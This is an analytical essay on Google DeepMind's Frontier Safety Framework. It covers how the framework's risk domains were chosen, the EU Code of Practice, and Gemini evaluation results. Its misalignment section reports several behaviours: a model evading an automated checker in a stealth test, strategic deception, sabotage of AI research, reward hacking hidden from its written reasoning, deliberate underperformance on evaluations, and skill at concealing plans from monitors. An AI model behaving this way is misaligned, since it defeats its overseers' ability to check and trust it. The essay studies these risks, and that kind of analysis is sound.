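AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in this kind of policy. Axios noted that OpenAI had removed persuasiveness as a specific risk category in 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

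A sceptic could point out that the most important effects may be too small to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each, where *p* is the share of people who would change their minds or act:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If *p* is about 50 percent, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 40,000 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 per group for each subject after combining the countries, which is enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. Their measures of belief are less precise, because each includes only some participants. One of the largest studies of its kind could therefore miss a model's effect even if it were large enough to decide a close election.

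It is also hard to decide what the threshold should cover. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders. In research by Hackenburg and colleagues, the amount of factual information affected persuasion more than personalisation did. If models persuade mainly with facts, a threshold for manipulative ability may miss much of their influence. A threshold for all persuasion would be too broad, since it would also cover a model that convinces smokers to quit.

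Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation is hard to measure. King attributes this to subtle changes in thought and behaviour that vary by topic, culture and context. In response, the company tests directly with people, in several subjects and countries, and measures tactics separately from results. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a representative pointed to new tests that included studies with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues add that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, so low-stakes experiments can still be a useful warning.

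The experiments answer the claim that nobody can measure persuasion, since they found clear effects, including on what people did with small amounts of their own money. The objection that nobody knows how much influence is too much still stands. Google DeepMind has published no odds ratio, number of people or amount of harm at which a model would reach the Critical Capability Level, and the experiments alone are not enough to set such a threshold.

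### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks before version 3.0. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", a legal term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models.

Under the Code, these developers adopt a safety framework much like Google DeepMind's. They must look for systemic risks through a structured process and also assess a fixed set of "specified" risks for every model. CSET lists these as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

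Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company expressed concern that the Code and the AI Act could slow down AI in Europe. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported on 1 August that Google was among the first 26 signatories. The AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose AI took effect the next day. According to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), compliance is simpler for signatories, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

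Google therefore had a practical reason to cover all four specified risks. The framework moved closer to the Code's list with each later version:

| Risk in the Code | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cyber offence | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Added under the same name | Covered |
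| Loss of control | Deceptive alignment in a separate section; machine learning research as misuse | Misalignment in a separate section; machine learning research as its own domain | Misalignment and machine learning research as one domain |

The last row suggests a possible reason for the merger in version 3.1. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, treats both misalignment and AI systems that create or improve other AI as possible sources of loss of control. The combined domain covers many of the same risks, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon uses the Code's name for it.

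The two definitions of harmful manipulation still differ. METR's draft describes it as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That could include fake comments on social media, which the CCL does not cover. If Google took the domain from the Code, it did not adopt the same definition.

#### Similar wording

The framework's wording is further evidence of the Code's influence. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said its reviews would assess whether the framework was appropriate for managing "systemic risk". Version 3.1 replaces that phrase with "significant and severe risk".

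Other similarities are harder to put down to chance:

| Subject | Code of Practice | Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|
| When to review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are "reasonable grounds" to think something has "materially undermined" its adequacy or the company's adherence | At least once a year, or sooner on nearly identical grounds (3.0 and 3.1) |
| Steps in assessing risk | Identify, analyse, decide whether the risk is acceptable, mitigate if not | The same steps in the same order (3.0) |
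| Other evidence | "Model-independent information" and "post-market monitoring" | The same two terms (3.0 and 3.1) |
| Record of changes | A log that says how and why the framework changed | A list of changes (3.1); only links to older versions (3.0) |
| Forecasts | Estimates of when models will reach higher levels of risk | None (3.0 and 3.1) |

METR's draft defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The announcement of version 3.0, by Flynn and colleagues, also uses these three verbs in the same order when it describes misaligned models.

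The public framework lacks these forecasts, so it does not contain everything the Code specifies. Google may include them in the unredacted version, which signatories make available to the EU's AI Office.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a less likely outside cause. It became law a week after Google DeepMind published version 3.0, although the bill was already public. Version 3.1 mentions the law only in a footnote. The footnote lists safety frameworks and related publications that informed Google DeepMind's framework, including a link to the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53.

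The footnote shows that Google DeepMind knew how a competitor had responded to the law, but not that the law affected the choice of domains. The manipulation CCL was already in place by then.

The GovAI analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published separate frameworks to meet their obligations in California and the EU, but Google DeepMind did not appear to have done so. Its framework may therefore have to both set safety policy and comply with regulation, which would make it more likely that legal requirements influenced its content.

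### Overlap and motive

Google DeepMind has never said that it added harmful manipulation because of the Code. Neither version 3.0 nor its announcement mentions the Code, and Flynn and colleagues credited research, experience with earlier versions and evolving best practice.

The research is a credible explanation for the addition because it began well before the final Code. Manipulation was already on the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, and El-Sayed and colleagues published their work 15 months before the Code. By September 2025, the company also had its new tests with human participants, which probably took months to prepare.

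But the research alone does not explain the timing, because Google DeepMind left manipulation out of version 2.0, which it published ten months after the paper by El-Sayed and colleagues. Between February and September, the company developed better tests, and Google signed a code that required it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Either change, or both, could have led to the new CCL.

Google and the Code could also have influenced each other before the Code was final. METR had based an earlier version of its example on the Code's third draft, so Google could have prepared for the requirement before July. Google also submitted comments during the drafting, and its own policies may have helped shape the Code.

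The two lists also have common sources. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, led the international report that Shah and colleagues cited when explaining which dangers most worried the AI safety community. Two groups that read the same research could arrive at similar lists independently, but that would not explain why they used the same phrases about reviewing a framework.

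Google DeepMind could have signed the Code without putting manipulation in its main safety policy, as OpenAI did. OpenAI had removed persuasiveness from its own categories before signing, and it later wrote a separate document for its legal obligations.

The shared wording makes it likely that the Code influenced how Google DeepMind wrote version 3.0. There is weaker evidence that the Code caused the company to add harmful manipulation, consisting of the timing, a matching name and a plausible incentive. If it did, the company added the domain for a different reason from the one given in the framework. Google DeepMind says in the framework that it chose domains where severe risks seemed most likely, whereas signatories must assess the Code's four risks regardless of how likely they think those risks are.

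## What tests of Gemini models show about the choice of domains

Google DeepMind says that severe risks from future models are most likely in the domains its framework covers. When it first said this in 2024, its own models were far from having most of the dangerous capabilities it was concerned about. In later tests, Gemini models reached the alert threshold for cyber first and the one for CBRN soon afterwards. No model up to Gemini 3 Pro came near the alert thresholds for harmful manipulation or AI research.

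This order only weakly supports the company's original choice of biosecurity and cyber, because the tests measure what models can do, while the claim is about where severe harm is most likely. The company also tests mainly for dangers already on its list.

### Thresholds reached so far

The table lists the first model to reach an alert threshold in each domain, and the models that the company could not rule out as having reached a CCL.

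| Domain | First model to reach an alert threshold | CCL not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon, according to press coverage |
| CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, at first; Gemini 4 Argon, according to press coverage |
| Harmful manipulation | None up to Gemini 3 Pro | None up to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Machine learning research | None up to Gemini 3 Pro | None up to Gemini 3 Pro |
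| Misalignment | None reported up to Gemini 3 Pro | None up to Gemini 3 Pro |

The results for the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemini 3 Pro come from Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* are from May and August 2025, so Gemini models reached the two alert thresholds within a few months of each other. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL.

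Press coverage from October 2026 said that Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. If the coverage is accurate, Google presumably could not rule out the CBRN TCL either, since a model that can help with a severe attack can probably help with a smaller one. Argon may have the dangerous capabilities, or the tests may have become too easy to show that it lacks them.

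Outsiders had little information about these assessments when they began. Fortune reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any documentation of its safety tests. The first model card was six pages long, and at least one AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google said that a more detailed report would follow and denied that it had broken its commitments. Google's report on Argon is more than 90 pages long.

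### Cybersecurity

The cyber results changed fastest. Google DeepMind's older set of challenges tests single steps of an attack. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 challenges at the level of an experienced professional, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but the company's experts thought it could probably have solved those in the intended way too.

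The models could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. They had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. If a model succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, its chance of solving the challenge within *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time therefore has about a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, but an 87 percent chance in 200. A score of 11 out of 12 can hide large differences in reliability. This way of counting makes sense if an attacker can easily keep trying, but it overstates the danger if the first failure alerts the victim.

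Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks, but how much this shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails 200 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 1.5 percent, but after 10 failures it could still be as high as 26 percent.

The newer challenges were needed because 11 of the 12 older ones had been solved, which left almost no room to measure further progress. The company had already retired its other cyber tests because they added little. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro did some well-defined tasks faster than people but had more trouble with hard ones. These results suggest that the model could save a skilled attacker time but not yet replace one.

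### CBRN

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model for which there was serious doubt about whether it had reached a CCL. Google DeepMind could not initially rule out that it had reached the CBRN threshold, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, which the company assessed under version 3.0's new definition, did not even reach the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on Cloning Scenarios, a set of questions about copying DNA in the laboratory. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers solving problems in complex virology experiments, did not change significantly. The model's status improved even though neither score fell significantly, so a reader who looked only at the status would wrongly conclude that it knew less about biology.

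Gemini 3 Pro's answers to open-ended questions lacked the detail that an attacker with few or moderate resources would need. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift.

Knowledge tests are becoming less useful in this domain. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests and clearly outscored human experts. VCT was an exception. Once several models score close to 100 percent, the test can't be used to judge whether the next one is more dangerous. A company that relied on such tests would find it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached a CCL, even if models had stopped improving at the practical steps that matter most.

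This makes the CBRN results weaker evidence than the cyber results, since in cyber, testers can watch a model fail to complete an attack.

### Safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's treatment of Argon shows that it thought misuse was most pressing in the cyber domain. Kovacs reported that the vetted cyber defenders who received the model first, through Google's Fairwind Program, got it without the usual guardrails. Argon might have reached the cyber CCL, but the CCL is about additional harm, and a hospital's security team that looks for flaws in its own software should add very little. The risk of giving defenders this access depends largely on how well Google checks the people it lets in.

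For other users, the safeguards matter more. In its report on Argon, Google evaluated how well its misuse safeguards covered cybersecurity and CBRN. It also tested whether people could get around the safeguards for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The chapter on misuse safeguards has no section on manipulation, and its part on jailbreaks has no section on radiological or nuclear harm.

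These choices give some indication of Google's priorities, though Google may also have chosen the areas where it had good tests. They fit the press coverage, since a company would test its safeguards hardest where it could no longer argue that the model was incapable.

### Harmful manipulation

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's count of manipulative tactics and its measurements of their effect on people pointed in different directions.

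To count manipulative tactics, the company had Gemini 3 Pro talk to another chatbot that played a user with a decision to make. It also examined the model's conversations with real people. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it was told only to help the user decide or to persuade the user.

The company measured the effect in a study of 610 people in the UK, separate from the nine larger experiments that Akbulut and colleagues published in 2026. In this study, 421 people discussed a subject with a model and 189 read cards with arguments. Both models influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. The company found no significant difference between the two models, and no result close to an alert threshold.

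The study was too small to detect modest differences. Even with 421 people per model discussing a choice such as whether to sign a petition, it would probably have missed a gap between the models of less than about 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro might therefore have been somewhat more persuasive than its predecessor without the study detecting it.

From one generation of Gemini models to the next, the number of hard cyber challenges solved almost doubled, while persuasion showed no clear change. As AI improves in general, its dangerous capabilities apparently don't all improve at the same speed. This is some reason to expect severe manipulation later than severe cyberattacks, though it doesn't suggest that manipulation would do less harm.

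Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and few of the answers were overtly harmful. This result doesn't show whether the model could change people's minds.

For Argon, Google devoted about 11 pages to the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for the CBRN one and two for cyber. The length shows that Google was putting real work into a domain it had called exploratory a year earlier. It is weak evidence of the size of the risk, since studies with human participants take longer to describe.

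### AI research

In 2025, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro's ability to do AI research mainly by RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that each take a person several hours. The company left out two tasks that require internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five, and for most of them the company counted the best result.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks: using small experiments to predict how a large training run will go, and making training code faster. It did about as well as they did on the remaining tasks, and its total score was still far below the alert threshold.

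The company concluded from this that the model could not yet speed up AI progress substantially either. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even there is unlikely to speed up research as a whole. That is fair for a model that works alone, but a model can also help a researcher by answering questions or finding bugs, which RE-Bench doesn't measure.

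By October 2026, Google was also looking at its own research. In its report on Argon, it found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

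The 88 percent figure is good evidence that the full automation CCL has not been reached, because a model that reached that CCL could do all of a team's work. A programmer who has to approve every change may still finish in a day what used to take a week, so the figure is poor evidence against the acceleration CCL having been reached. The steady index is better evidence on acceleration, although it shows changes only after a delay.

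None of this counts against the choice of domain, which concerns what future models might do.

### Misalignment

In the misalignment tests, Gemini 3 Pro showed more of a tendency toward misaligned behavior than an ability to carry it out. Google DeepMind gave the model 11 challenges in situational awareness and four in stealth. In one situational awareness challenge, the model has to notice that its settings limit it to answers too short for its task, and then change them. In one stealth challenge, it works in customer support and can save time by breaking rules, but an automatic system occasionally checks its work. To get the best score, it has to figure out how the checks work and break the rules when they are unlikely to catch it.

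Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 and one of the four. The company's researchers think that to cause severe harm, a model would need only basic situational awareness but as much stealth as the most skilled people, and Gemini 3 Pro was far from meeting that standard.

Outside testers nevertheless found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not reliably succeed at sabotage that took many steps. The company accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough. These findings support including the domain because they show that part of the danger, a propensity to deceive, already exists in a model too weak to do much harm.

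Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game the way it was graded.

Google also examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grading had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from the Argon report. Signs of reward hacking, getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words about such tricks became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of tricks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

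At the start of training, a person who relied on the model to mention its tricks would have missed 112 of every 1,000. If the number of tricks also grew by 26 percent, to 1,260, that person would have missed about 459 of them by the end, or four times as many. In a similar run without this pressure, the model mentioned its tricks at about the same rate throughout.

This matters because one of the framework's safeguards against misalignment is reading a model's reasoning. The company had found 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning comprehensible, but comprehensible reasoning can still leave out a trick the model used.

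Misalignment could also make the results in every other domain less reliable. A model that recognises that its knowledge of weapons is being tested might give poor answers on purpose. Google considered this for Argon in a section of its CBRN assessment on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Gemini 3 Pro's low stealth scores make it unlikely that the model did this. As models get better at stealth, the company will need other evidence that a low score in biology or cyber reflects a model's real ability.

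### From capability to likelihood

Reaching an alert threshold shows that a model has gained an ability. The tests don't measure most of the other factors that determine expected harm, such as how many people would try to misuse the ability.

The thresholds are also hard to compare between domains. If a company set its alert threshold at half the ability that the CCL requires for cyber, and at nine tenths for manipulation, a model 60 percent of the way to both CCLs would reach only the cyber threshold. Google DeepMind has not published enough about its alert thresholds for outsiders to correct for this.

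Some domains would probably come first even if they were not especially dangerous. AI companies train their models to program well, and many of the same skills are useful for hacking. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 percent chance that cyber is among the most dangerous domains. If it is, they would expect a model as good as Gemini 3 Pro to reach the alert threshold with a probability of 90 percent. If it isn't, they would still expect this with a probability of 80 percent, simply because the model is good at programming. When the model reaches the threshold, their confidence should rise to:

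0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The numbers are invented, but the increase stays small as long as the two expectations are similar. The result would be more informative in a domain where nobody was trying to improve the models.

Real incidents would be better evidence of harm, but safeguards make an absence of incidents hard to interpret. Google DeepMind kept its cyber and CBRN safeguards in place after models reached the alert thresholds. If nobody then uses Gemini in a catastrophic attack, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may already have been small. Stronger safeguards make it harder to judge the choice of domains from a lack of attacks.

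### Dangers outside the list

Results from the listed domains can't show that the list is complete. For instance, a future model might be able to set off a financial crisis by trading in ways no regulator had foreseen, without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

Autonomy shows how testing can follow the framework's list of domains. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 for self-proliferation shortly before autonomy became a domain. After removing the domain, it included no self-proliferation result in its summary of the key findings for Gemini 3 Pro. Models' ability to self-proliferate has probably grown a great deal since 2024, but the summary doesn't show how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the autonomy threshold in version 1.0 of the framework.

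Developers can miss a capability within a listed domain if no test for it exists. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this skill did not exist yet. A model with this skill may be able to hide its plans from a monitor.

Google DeepMind has some protection against such gaps. It tests general abilities such as coding and reasoning throughout development, and a sudden improvement could prompt a closer look. It has also tested for dangers before the framework listed them, as it did with persuasion and chemical weapons on Gemini 1.0, so its tests need not be limited to the listed domains.

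Google DeepMind could search more openly for dangers by asking specialists in finance, energy or law what serious damage they could do with a new model, and by publishing the dangers it considered and rejected. This search would also miss some dangers, but it would at least make it possible to compare those the framework covers with those it leaves out.

### Whether results changed the list

When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had incorporated lessons from implementing earlier versions, but it did not say which lessons led to which changes. The table compares the main changes with the test results that came before them.

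| Change | Earlier test results | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy removed (2.0) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro completed none of the ten self-proliferation tasks | Its threat models, and overlap with the new section on misalignment |
| Harmful manipulation added (3.0) | Gemini 1.0 models were less convincing than people when they lied | Its research on manipulation |
| CBRN TCL added (3.1) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold; Gemini 3 Pro did not | Significant risks may appear below the CCLs |
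| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL added (3.1) | Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges | Misalignment risks may begin at this level |

The company doesn't cite a test result as the reason for any of these changes. It added manipulation although no model had shown alarming persuasive power, which is consistent with choosing domains based on research, outside expectations or both. The removal of autonomy is consistent with the early models' poor results, but the company didn't mention those results.

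The CBRN TCL is the most likely exception. With Deep Think, the company was unsure whether the model was dangerous enough for a CCL, and a lower threshold lets it act in such cases. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, five months before the TCL appeared, Google DeepMind wrote that it wanted to assess risks in proportion to their severity and "address them before CCLs are reached". A TCL lets it do this, but the connection with Deep Think is still an inference.

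Test results seem to have influenced how Google DeepMind measures danger more than which dangers it lists. They led the company to replace easy cyber challenges with harder ones, and the doubt about Deep Think may have contributed to the new definition of the CBRN CCL. That definition may well be better, but a company that changes a threshold soon after a model approaches it should expect some suspicion. Google DeepMind could have reduced this suspicion by publishing Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN status under both the old and new definitions, so that readers could see how much of the difference came from the model rather than the threshold.
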